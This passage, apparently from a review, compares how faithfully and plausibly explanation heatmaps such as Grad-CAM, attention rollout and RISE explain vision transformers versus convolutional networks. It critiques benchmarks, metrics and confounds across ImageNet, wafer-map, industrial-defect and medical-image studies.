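On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM puts 27% of its energy on the object, not much more than a uniform heatmap would. EfficientViT has the same 7×7 final grid as Swin and PVT-v2, so a missing or coarser grid can't be the reason. Nishankar and colleagues point to linear attention, which lets every cell draw on the whole image. The strength of the final features varies less across the grid in EfficientViT, with a standard deviation of 0.29 times the mean, compared with 0.56 in Swin. They argue that this lower contrast between object and background makes Grad-CAM's weighted sum form a sharp peak in the wrong place.

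The measurement, which covers 20 images and two kinds of network, fits the explanation. But ViT-B/16 also mixes information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM localises well on it. The failure affects Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ much more than the gradient methods. VarGrad scores 0.57 on the network where Grad-CAM fails, about as well as on ResNet-50.

A heatmap can also localise the object poorly and still be faithful. On Faithfulness Estimate, Grad-CAM scores 0.149 and 0.114 on the two EfficientViTs, better than on any other transformer in the benchmark. On MaxViT-S, where it puts the most energy on the object, it scores −0.093. EfficientViT may use the background regions that Grad-CAM marks, or Faithfulness Estimate may be too unreliable to compare networks. The benchmark can't show whether either explanation is right, so the researchers' description of the EfficientViT result as a "collapse"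 is justified only for plausibility.

### Grad-CAM++ and global attention

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. Grad-CAM++, a 2018 refinement, first gives every cell its own weight. For cell $(i,j)$ of feature map $A^k$ and class score $Y^c$, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}.$$

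The denominator can come close to zero. If the second derivative is 1 and the sum is −1.9, the weight is $1/(2 - 1.9) = 10$. If the sum changes to −1.99, the weight becomes 100, and at −2.01 it is −100. A tiny change in the image can therefore invert the heatmap.

The benchmark measures this instability with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap after small changes to the image (lower is more stable). Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. The researchers repeated the test for both methods on 100 images with their own code to rule out a software error. An undefined map has the same value everywhere.

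| Network | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Grad-CAM++, undefined maps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 11.5 | 78 |
| MobileViT | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 23,000 | 16 |
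| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 70 | 10 |

They argue that global attention ties every token to the class score, so the sum in the denominator has many terms of different signs and can cancel the first part. With windowed or reduced attention, they argue, each cell depends on few others and the denominator stays away from zero. The table fits this explanation, since Grad-CAM++ goes wrong only on networks where all cells can interact freely.

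The formula doesn't fully support this account. On both Swin and the ViT, the sum runs over every cell of the feature map, and the third derivative, taken at cell $(i,j)$, is a common factor in all its terms. Windowed attention therefore doesn't shorten the sum. Whether the sum cancels depends on the signs of the activations $A_{ab}^k$ and the size of the derivatives, and the researchers report no measurements of either.

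The repeat also suggests that implementation details can affect the measured stability of ordinary Grad-CAM as much as the choice of network. Grad-CAM's average Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main benchmark but 0.27 in the repeat, a difference the researchers attributed to the software and the choice of layer. In the main benchmark, Grad-CAM was seven times less stable on the ViT than on ResNet-50, which scored 0.273. In the repeat, it was about as stable on the ViT as on the ResNet, which scored 0.32.

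### Stable but diffuse heatmaps

Attention rollout had the best Max-Sensitivity score in the benchmark, 0.090, which means its heatmaps were the most stable. But they were nearly flat, and their peak fell inside the bounding box for 64% of the images, barely more often than a random point would. Stability is useful only alongside evidence of faithfulness, because a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. Rollout's Faithfulness Estimate was negative.

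VarGrad measures the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image. It localised the object well on several networks but was the least stable method on Swin-B, at 73.5 compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2. A handful of images with extreme values dominate the average. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesise that noise near the border of an attention window makes the gradients jump.

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

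To test whether a method that works well on one network also works well on another, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where identical rankings would give 1 and random ones about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

These rankings come from the pointing game, which the researchers consider saturated. Eight methods score between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, so their order is partly accidental, which lowers the correlation with any other network. The rankings by Faithfulness Estimate are more direct evidence about faithfulness. Across the eleven shared methods, the correlation computed from the published scores is 0.49 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and 0.15 between ResNet-50 and MaxViT-S. Neither correlation is high enough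 to justify choosing a method for a transformer by its score on a ResNet.

In an earlier benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics, eleven of them for faithfulness. For images they used a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet (another convolutional network) and a DeiT, on ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite pictures. Their conclusion was more optimistic. Rankings of methods usually carried over between architectures, and they found no evidence that the methods behave fundamentally differently on transformers. LRP and the Grad-CAM family were the exceptions.

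In the image tests, Grad-CAM ranked third for faithfulness on the convolutional networks among the 14 methods that run on both kinds of network, and tied for sixth on the transformer. When the three attention methods are included, it tied for ninth out of 17 on the transformer. Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth to eleventh among the same 14 methods. Expected Gradients, another name for GradientSHAP, ranked first on both kinds of network.

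The two studies disagree partly because Klein and colleagues averaged ranks over many metrics and three datasets, which reduces the influence of any one test, while the 2026 correlation uses a single metric. Their 2024 study also included only one image transformer, a plain one, so it couldn't detect failures specific to linear attention or MaxViT's grid. Its scores come from 50 images per combination of network, dataset, method and metric.

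Averaging the metrics hides how often they contradict each other. In the combined image results from all three networks, Chefer's relevance method ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness metrics, including ROAD, but sixteenth on Faithfulness Correlation and last on another. GradientSHAP ranked second on Faithfulness Estimate in 2024, but in the 2026 scores it ranked ninth of eleven on ResNet-50 and third on ViT-B/16. The two studies used different group sizes, and Klein and colleagues kept only positive values, while Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values.

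Klein and colleagues also asked whether users should choose a transformer so that they can use attention methods. Attention methods were more stable than the general ones, but the difference in faithfulness was insignificant. The study compares methods by rank, so it doesn't measure whether the same method is more faithful on a DeiT than on a ResNet. A method can rank first on both networks and still be much more faithful on one of them.

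## Does the advantage come from the network or from the explanation method?

If attention rollout on a transformer outscores Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, the advantage could come from the network, the explanation method, or both. Jia and colleagues' wafer study, published in May 2026, starts with such a comparison and adds controls that show where most of the transformer's lead comes from.

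### The wafer-map result

The images come from WM-811K, a public collection of 811,457 silicon wafer maps. Each pixel marks a chip that passed its test, a chip that failed, or the background around the wafer. People have sorted 172,950 of the maps into nine classes, such as "Center" (failures clustered in the middle) and "Scratch". About 85% of these are in the class "None", meaning they have no defect pattern.

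Jia and colleagues resized the maps to 64×64 pixels and trained four networks on them from scratch, each with three random seeds. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network without attention, and their ResNet18 has small attention blocks that reweight its feature maps. Swin-Tiny is the hierarchical transformer, and ViT-Tiny is a plain one with 4×4-pixel patches. The team explained each network with its usual method and scored 198 test maps per seed, spread evenly over the classes, or 594 per network. Both tests used zeros as the fill. Balanced accuracy is the average of the nine per-class accuracies.

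| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention blocks, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |

The ViT led for every seed and in every class except "Near-full", one of the nine, where the defect covers almost the whole wafer. The usual distortion from missing pixels doesn't explain the lead, because it would help a network on one score and hurt it on the other, and the ViT does better on both. Deleting pixels in random order also gave nearly the same score on all four networks, between 0.475 and 0.508.

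### Lower accuracy and lower confidence

The ViT was the least accurate of the four networks. A less accurate classifier may rely on a few obvious pixels, which would make its heatmaps easier to get right. Its deletion curve may also start from a lower confidence.

Jia and colleagues tested the first possibility by keeping only the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly. On these, the ViT scored 0.216, Swin 0.452, the ResNet 0.499 and DenseNet 0.554, so the gap remained.

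That check doesn't cover confidence, because a network can classify an image correctly with low confidence. The study doesn't report starting confidences, but removing the top 20% of the pixels lowered the ViT's confidence by 0.589 on average, so its average starting confidence must have been at least that high. Dividing its deletion score by 0.589 to correct for starting confidence therefore gives at most about 0.38. The same correction can only raise the other networks' scores, which are already above 0.43. Lower starting confidence in the ViT may have widened the gap but can't have produced all of it.

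### Filling in the missing pairs

The main comparison covers four pairs of network and explanation method. The control experiments add several more pairs, which let us compare networks using the same method. The table gives deletion scores from one training run per network.

| Network | Random order | Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention | Rollout | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention blocks | 0.498 | 0.486 | – | – | 0.091 |
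| DenseNet121 | 0.508 | 0.544 | – | – | 0.130 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.475 | 0.440 | – | – | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.480 | 0.492 | 0.340 | 0.221 | 0.093 |

With RISE, the four networks score between 0.091 and 0.130, and the ViT no longer leads. Grad-CAM scores about as badly as a random order on every network. So the ViT won the main comparison by a large margin against three sets of heatmaps that carried almost no information about what the networks used.

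The scores also allow a rough split of the gap between the ViT with rollout and the ResNet with Grad-CAM. Going from one pair to the other by way of RISE gives

$$0.221 - 0.486 = \underbrace{(0.221 - 0.093)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{(0.093 - 0.091)}_{\text{network}} + \underbrace{(0.091 - 0.486)}_{\text{method}} = -0.265.$$

Changing the network accounts for 0.002 of the gap, and the rest comes from changing the explanation method. Jia and colleagues also conclude that the gap comes from the explanation method rather than from what the networks learned.

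RISE is an imperfect control, though, because it measures much the same thing as the deletion test, with the same fill, which gives it an advantage on that test. Its scores are also close to the floor. With 20 deletion steps, a confidence that started at 1 and fell to zero at the first step would still give a score of 0.025, so there is little room for the networks' scores to differ. The control does show that a small set of pixels drives the answer in all four networks, but it is weaker evidence that their heatmaps would be equally faithful with an ordinary method.

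### Heatmaps with four values

One possible reason Grad-CAM failed so badly here is low resolution. Swin's heatmaps have only four values, compared with 256 for rollout on the ViT. A standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 would shrink these images to the same 2×2 cells, and Jia and colleagues describe the Grad-CAM maps of both as locked to one quadrant of the wafer.

A 2×2 heatmap can't single out the middle of an image. Under linear interpolation, the centre of the enlarged map is the average of the four cells, so cells of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a centre of 0.3 and a peak in one corner. The results by class fit this limit. On "Center" wafers, the ViT's deletion score was 0.073, while the other three networks scored 0.367 to 0.476. On "Near-full" wafers, which have no small defect to locate, all four networks scored between 0.151 and 0.195. For one "Center" wafer, Grad-CAM on DenseNet peaked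 in the lower left, while occlusion on the same network marked the middle. DenseNet had evidently used the central defect even though its Grad-CAM map didn't show it.

The ResNet's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. Coarseness alone doesn't explain this, because four cells are enough to pick the right quadrant. A likely reason is that the network is so deep that each cell in its final feature map can draw on the entire 64-pixel image, so a cell's position need not match that of the evidence.

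### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues propose a more general explanation, the native-readout hypothesis, which holds that an explanation method should be more faithful the closer it stays to the operations that produce the network's answer. They measure closeness by how fine the resulting map is and by whether the method uses those operations directly, as rollout uses attention matrices, or estimates importance from gradients, as Grad-CAM does. The hypothesis implies that rollout on a ViT should be more faithful than Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, that the faithfulness ranking should not follow accuracy, and that a method like RISE, which does not use the network's internals, should shrink the gap between the two networks.

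It also implies that Swin's results should resemble those of the convolutional networks. Swin uses attention but keeps a spatial grid, so it suits Grad-CAM rather than rollout. Its Grad-CAM score of 0.432 lies between the ViT's and the convolutional networks', which Jia and colleagues count as support. The support is thin, because Swin has the worst insertion score of the four, and in the run with a random control, Grad-CAM improved on the random order by only 0.035. The Swin results do show that attention alone doesn't produce better heatmaps.

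To find out what makes rollout work, they explained the same ViT in three ways. Rollout scored 0.211 over three seeds, the last layer's attention alone scored 0.367, and Grad-CAM scored 0.492. They attribute the difference between Grad-CAM and last-layer attention to reading attention directly, and the difference between last-layer attention and rollout to depth, meaning the multiplication of attention across all twelve layers. Directness accounts for 42% of the total gap of about 0.30 between rollout and the convolutional networks, and depth for 52%. The remaining 6% is the difference between Grad-CAM on the ViT and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks, so it is the share that belongs to the network. They put it down to the two effects not adding up exactly, but successive differences along a single path always add up.

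The split between directness and depth is less certain than the percentages make it seem, because the Grad-CAM figure comes from one training run and the other two are averages over three runs. In what appears to be the same run as the Grad-CAM figure, rollout scored 0.221 and last-layer attention 0.340. Using those scores, the directness step is 0.152 and the depth step is 0.119, so directness has the larger share instead of depth.

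The Grad-CAM score of 0.492 may come from blank heatmaps. The patch tokens that leave a ViT's last layer, which Cheng et al. (2025) describe as untrained, have zero gradient, so Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the network. Jia and colleagues applied it to the last layer without specifying where in that layer, and their example Grad-CAM heatmap for the ViT is blank. They report checking that the gradients were not zero for the ResNet and DenseNet, but not for the ViT. A blank heatmap ranks pixels arbitrarily, and 0.492 is close to the 0.480 that a random order scores. If the heatmaps were blank, the directness step measures how much last-layer attention improves on chance.

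The same doubt affects their answer to the resolution problem. They argue that the ViT's fine grid can't explain its lead because Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the same ViT with the same patches. But if those Grad-CAM maps were blank, the comparison can't show whether a finer grid helps. They suggest experiments to test this, using a ViT with 8-pixel patches and images of 128×128 pixels, but haven't run them.

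It is also debatable which method is closer to the network's decision. If the ResNet18 keeps its usual last step, Grad-CAM's sum before the ReLU splits the class score exactly among the cells, whereas rollout ignores both the value vectors and the class. By that reading, Grad-CAM on a ResNet is the more direct method, and the hypothesis would predict the opposite result. Jia and colleagues present the hypothesis as a guide to matching methods to networks, not a guarantee, since RISE beat every customary method on the wafer maps.

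### Blur instead of zeros

Zero is a natural fill for wafer maps because it already means "no wafer here". Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with a blurred copy of the image as the fill.

| Network and method | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention blocks, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |

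When the highlighted pixels are blurred instead of set to zero, the ResNet scores best, and the ViT drops from a clear first place to roughly level with DenseNet and Swin. (The paper calls the ViT the worst, though Swin's score is slightly worse.) Rollout highlights small spots. Setting a spot to zero removes the failed chips in it, whereas blurring mixes in the surrounding pixels and can leave a trace of the defect. Grad-CAM highlights broader regions, and its scores worsen less with blurring.

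Neither fill is neutral, because zeros put a hole inside the wafer, blur creates half-failed chips, and the training data would rarely have included either. The blur test has no random order for comparison, so we can't tell whether the ResNet's 0.559 reflects a better heatmap. Jia and colleagues also didn't repeat the RISE control with blur, so the convergence of the four networks has been shown only for zeros.

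### Defects on manufactured objects

Jia and colleagues also used MVTec AD, a dataset of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and material, such as leather and transistors, with the defects outlined. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and learned only to tell good items from defective ones. The researchers trained each network once and made heatmaps for 200 defective test images. They also measured the overlap between heatmap and defect, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers.

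| Network and customary method | Deletion | Deletion with RISE | Insertion | Insertion with RISE | Overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention blocks, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.244 |

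The ViT with rollout now has the worst deletion score and the best overlap. A quality inspector would probably prefer its heatmaps, although they are the least faithful by the deletion test. The overlap figures are rough because the procedure marks about half of each image, so a defect that covers 5% of the image could reach an overlap of at most 0.10, even with a perfect heatmap.

Grad-CAM beat RISE on deletion for the three networks with a spatial grid, but rollout lost to RISE on the ViT. Jia and colleagues regard this as further evidence that Swin belongs with the convolutional networks. They suggest that the pretrained networks' features differ so much that the network now matters more than the explanation method. They also note that the ViT was again the least accurate, at 87% compared with 92% to 94% for the others.

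RISE's scores point to another problem. Its deletion scores were 0.938 on DenseNet and 0.989 on the ViT with finer masks, which means that each network's average confidence stayed about that high as the picture went from intact to entirely black. A network trained to detect damage may well classify blacked-out areas as damage. If its confidence hardly changes from mask to mask, RISE can't tell which areas matter and returns noise, which would explain why finer masks didn't generally help. This can't be the full explanation, because Grad-CAM's lower scores suggest that the order and shape of the blacked-out areas still matter. Each network's confidence on an all-black image would help to settle the question, but the study doesn't report it.

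### One method on several ImageNet networks

The convergence under RISE doesn't carry over to ImageNet either. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ran RISE on a ResNet-101, a ViT-Large and a Swin-Large, using 5,000 correctly classified images per network. They also tested their own method, LIMA, which divides the image into 49 regions and orders them by adding the most useful one at each step. Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, used LTX on a ResNet-101 and a ViT-Base. LTX trains a copy of the network to produce a mask that hides as much of the image as possible while preserving the prediction, then tunes the copy further on each image.

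Each cell gives the deletion score, the insertion score and the difference between them (a higher difference is better). Taking the difference removes much of the distortion caused by missing pixels.

| Explanation method | ResNet-101 | ViT | Swin-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.110 / 0.492 / 0.382 | 0.195 / 0.618 / 0.423 | 0.334 / 0.566 / 0.232 |
| LIMA | 0.057 / 0.654 / 0.597 | 0.099 / 0.741 / 0.641 | 0.137 / 0.763 / 0.626 |
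| LTX | 0.092 / 0.505 / 0.413 | 0.111 / 0.544 / 0.433 | – |

With every method, the ResNet has the better deletion score and the ViT the better insertion score. RISE's deletion scores differ threefold between networks. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores varies less, and with LIMA it is between 0.60 and 0.64 for every network. Swin scores poorly with RISE but as well as the others with LIMA, so its low RISE score is due more to the method than to the network.

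LIMA and LTX come close to optimising for the test. LIMA searches by trying out partial images, and Barkan and colleagues used scores like the test's to decide when to stop tuning LTX. The results therefore show roughly how well a heatmap can score on each network, not what a user of Grad-CAM would get. Barkan and colleagues also think the ResNet is at a disadvantage because its LTX maps have only 7×7 cells, compared with 14×14 for the ViT, and must be enlarged more.

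With Grad-CAM, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.39 on the ResNet and 0.06 on the ViT. Comparing the networks with Grad-CAM would show a clear advantage for the convolutional network, while comparing them with LTX would show a near tie. Using the same method on both networks doesn't make the comparison fair if that method suits one of them badly.

### A crossed experiment

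Separating the network from the method requires a crossed design, in which every method runs on every network. For a score $S(n, m)$ of network $n$ with method $m$, the comparison between networks A and B is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(S(A,m) - S(B,m)\big),$$

averaged over $M$ shared methods and reported for each of them as well. If the sign changes from method to method, the average describes the choice of methods more than the networks. On ImageNet, for example, the gap between insertion and deletion was larger for ResNet-101 than for Swin-Large with RISE, but smaller with LIMA. Rollout can't enter the average because it runs on only one kind of network. It belongs in a separate comparison with the best shared method on the ViT, which would show what access to attention adds.

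The heatmaps should be compared at the same resolution. At 256×256 pixels, a network that shrinks its input 32-fold has an 8×8 grid, and a ViT with 16-pixel patches has a 16×16 grid. Averaging the ViT's map over blocks of 2×2 patches gives both maps the same 64 cells, so removing a cell removes the same area of the image for both networks. On the wafer maps this would leave four cells, which can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the images would have to be larger. The full-resolution scores are still worth reporting because a finer heatmap is useful, but they should not be taken as evidence that the coarser map is wrong about the network.

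The test should use several fills, because a single fill can reverse the ranking, as blur did. Each network should also have a version trained on images with the same kind of hole. A method such as RISE should use a different fill from the test, so that its heatmaps aren't fitted to the test. Reporting each network's starting confidence and its results for a random removal order, with holes of the same shape, would make the remaining differences easier to interpret.

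The sample also has to include enough networks. Jia and colleagues computed narrow confidence intervals from 594 heatmaps per design, but they caution that these intervals reflect variation between images, not between trained networks. Their 2,376 heatmaps come from twelve trained networks of four designs, only one of which is a plain ViT. A general claim about transformers would need several transformer designs and several convolutional ones, each trained more than once and matched as closely as possible in accuracy.

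## Do transformer heatmaps agree better with human judgement?

Much of the case for transformers rests on people judging that their heatmaps mark the right things. Such agreement is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, not that they are faithful. Suppose one network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from the state of the lungs, and another from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. Faithful heatmaps would match a radiologist's annotations for the first network but not for the second, where the low score would reflect a flaw in the network. A method that outlined the lungs in every X-ray would score well on both networks and hide the second one's reliance on the label.

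A transformer's heatmaps may agree better with human judgement because the model relies on the same evidence as people do, or because its explanation method tends to mark conspicuous objects. Some measures of agreement also give higher scores to heatmaps of a certain size, whatever they mark.

### Counting the pixels that match

The highest agreement figures come from a medical comparison. In *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base to separate healthy from diseased images in VinDr-CXR (18,000 chest X-rays) and Mini-DDSM (10,000 mammograms). Radiologists had marked the suspicious areas in both collections. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the network classified correctly, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it classified correctly.

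| Images | Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 78.6% | 66.3% | 88.07% |
| Chest X-rays | ViT-Base | 77.4% | 61.3% | 84.8% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms | ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 94.85% |
| Mammograms | ViT-Base | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 96.96% |

To measure agreement, the researchers thresholded each heatmap at 0.5, so that every pixel was either marked or unmarked. They then calculated the share of pixels on which the heatmap and the annotation matched, and averaged it over the test images. Pixels that both leave unmarked count as matches, and these make up nearly all of the pixels in most medical images.

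If a lesion covers 5 of an image's 100 cells, a heatmap that marks the whole lesion and 8 cells around it agrees with the radiologist on 92 cells, while a blank heatmap agrees on 95. The overlap score that Jia and colleagues used for defects (shared area divided by combined area) would give the useful heatmap $5/13 \approx 0.38$ and the blank one 0.

Healthy images make this worse. The radiologists marked nothing on them, so the score depends only on how little the heatmap marks, and a blank heatmap scores 100%. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the table imply that about two thirds of the test X-rays were healthy. If the ResNet's heatmaps covered an extra 6.65% of the image in areas that no radiologist had marked, that alone would explain the whole gap on the X-rays. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much each heatmap marked or what a blank one would score.

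The explanation method also differed between the networks. The ViT's heatmaps came from attention rollout, and the ResNet's came from occlusion with a grey square. Occlusion gave one map of regions tied to a correct answer and one of regions tied to a wrong answer. The researchers combined the two, which may well have enlarged the marked area.

Training differed too. The ResNet kept its ImageNet features and learned only a new final classifier, while the ViT first spent 100 passes learning to reconstruct medical images with three quarters of each hidden. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that each network got the training usual for its type. The study can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of training and the explanation method. Although the ViT's heatmaps agreed well with radiologists on chest X-rays, it missed 39% of the diseased ones, against 21%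 for the ResNet.

### The same method on both kinds of network

A study that used a better measure, and the same explanation methods for both kinds of network, is less favourable to transformers. *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) used 100 ImageNet photographs from a benchmark in which people had marked the areas that mattered to them. It compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B6, with two transformers, a small Swin and a small CaiT (a variant of the ViT). The explanation methods were Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels. The main score is the overlap between heatmap and human mask, so background that both leave out doesn't raise it.

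| Explanation method | ResNet-101 | EfficientNet-B6 | Swin | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.264 | 0.101 |

With XRAI, both convolutional networks match people much better than either transformer. With Grad-CAM, Swin moves from last place to first. Only Swin shows this reversal, although Morrison and colleagues summarise it as favouring attention-based networks. CaiT has the lowest Grad-CAM score of the four, the transformers average 0.18 against 0.20 for the convolutional networks, and Swin's lead over ResNet-101 isn't statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues call their work preliminary, and 100 images is a small sample, but the results still show that changing the heatmap method can reorder the networks.

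*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, May 2026) reports a larger comparison, of nine convolutional networks and two ViTs on three sets of images. Each set comes with outlines of the relevant area: infected lung tissue in X-rays of COVID patients, cats and dogs in photographs, and the affected area in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Cedro and Chlebus trained three copies of each network and scored five explanation methods on 200 test images per copy. One of these methods, feature permutation, swaps a 16×16-pixel patch between images and measures how much the network's performance drops.

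Their main measure is Relevance Rank Accuracy, the share of the heatmap's $K$ highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the outline. For example, if the outline has 9,000 pixels and 2,700 of the heatmap's top 9,000 fall inside it, the score is 0.30. A random ranking would on average score the outline's share of the image, about 0.18 for the COVID images and 0.30 for the pets. The table compares the pretrained ResNet-50 with the pretrained ViT-B/16.

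| Explanation method | COVID, ResNet-50 | COVID, ViT-B/16 | Pets, ResNet-50 | Pets, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.266 | 0.195 | 0.458 | 0.313 |
| Feature permutation | 0.292 | 0.302 | 0.372 | 0.338 |
| Saliency | 0.247 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.201 | 0.211 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

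The ViT scores higher with four of the five methods on the COVID images, and the ResNet scores higher with all five on the pets. Apart from Grad-CAM, the gaps are mostly small, and several scores are close to those of a random ranking. The ViT was also pretrained on about 14 million photographs, and the ResNet on just over a million. The paper's significance tests compare model sizes within each family, so they don't test whether ResNets or ViTs localise better.

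Grad-CAM is the only method with a large gap, and the cause is probably technical. Cedro and Chlebus applied it to the ViTs at a normalisation layer at the end of the last block, where the patch tokens have zero gradient if the classifier uses only the class token. Consistent with this, the ViT's Grad-CAM maps score hardly better than a random ranking on either set. They also barely changed when the researchers shuffled all the pixels of the image, whereas the ResNets' maps did change.

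The clearest negative result was for collapsed lungs, where no combination of method and network, of either kind, scored above 0.033. A random ranking would score about 0.014. The networks could still detect the condition, with an AUC (the probability that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one) between 0.77 and 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the networks relied on cues outside the annotated area, such as artefacts of how the images were taken. If so, a heatmap that missed the outline could still be faithful. Low resolution may also explain the poor scores, at least for Grad-CAM, because the average outline covers only 709 pixels and a single cell of the ResNet-50's grid covers 1,024.

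### What annotators prefer, and whether size helps

People can also rate heatmaps directly, instead of outlining where they would look. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) collected such ratings in a dataset called PASTA. Twenty-four trained annotators rated 21,100 explanations of image classifications on a five-point scale, with five annotators per explanation. One question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would have explained the predicted class.

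Averaged over the heatmap methods, the annotators generally preferred explanations of a ResNet-50 to those of a ViT-B or of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the field developed many of its methods on ResNet-50, so the methods may be tuned to that network. Their methods include many relatives of Grad-CAM, along with LIME and SHAP, but none that uses attention weights. The result therefore doesn't contradict the pneumothorax study, in which radiologists found attention-based maps useful more often than Grad-CAM maps. It does count against the idea that people find a transformer's heatmaps better whatever the method.

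The researchers also trained a model to predict the annotators' ratings and used it to compare four sizes of CLIP. For methods that plot internal activations, the predicted rating fell as the network grew, most sharply from ViT-B to ViT-L. For methods that alter the image and watch the output, it didn't fall noticeably. The researchers think the most likely cause is the tokens with long vectors that Darcet and colleagues found on plain background in large ViTs. The predicted ratings correlate with the real ones at only about 0.5, so small differences between sizes mean little.

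Cedro and Chlebus also found that larger networks don't generally do better. Of their 90 tests within network families, 42 showed a significant difference between sizes, and the largest network scored highest in only 11 of them. Most of the differences were tiny. On the pets, ViT-B/16 scored higher than ViT-L/16 with all three gradient methods, although ViT-L has more than three times as many parameters.

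### Heatmaps that change when the answer changes

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) concluded that most explanation methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks, the conclusion most favourable to transformers. Their score is based on two expectations about how a good heatmap behaves and involves no human judgement of the heatmaps.

Consistency is the expectation that a heatmap stays the same when the network's answer does. The researchers altered each image, for instance by blurring it, changing its contrast, flipping it or rotating it. Where the answer survived, they compared the two heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. For flips and rotations they first turned the second heatmap back. Sensitivity is the opposite expectation, that the heatmap changes when the answer changes. The answer could change because of an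 alteration to the image, or because an earlier stage of the same network's training gave a different one. Sensitivity is the average of $1 - \text{SSIM}$ over these cases. COSE combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

If the heatmaps have an average similarity of 0.9 when the answer stays the same and 0.7 when it changes, then consistency is 0.9, sensitivity is 0.3 and COSE is $0.54/1.2 = 0.45$. A heatmap that never changed would have a consistency of 1, a sensitivity of 0 and a COSE of 0.

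Daroya and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on four designs and five image collections. Averaging their published scores over the collections gives these percentages for four of the methods:

| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
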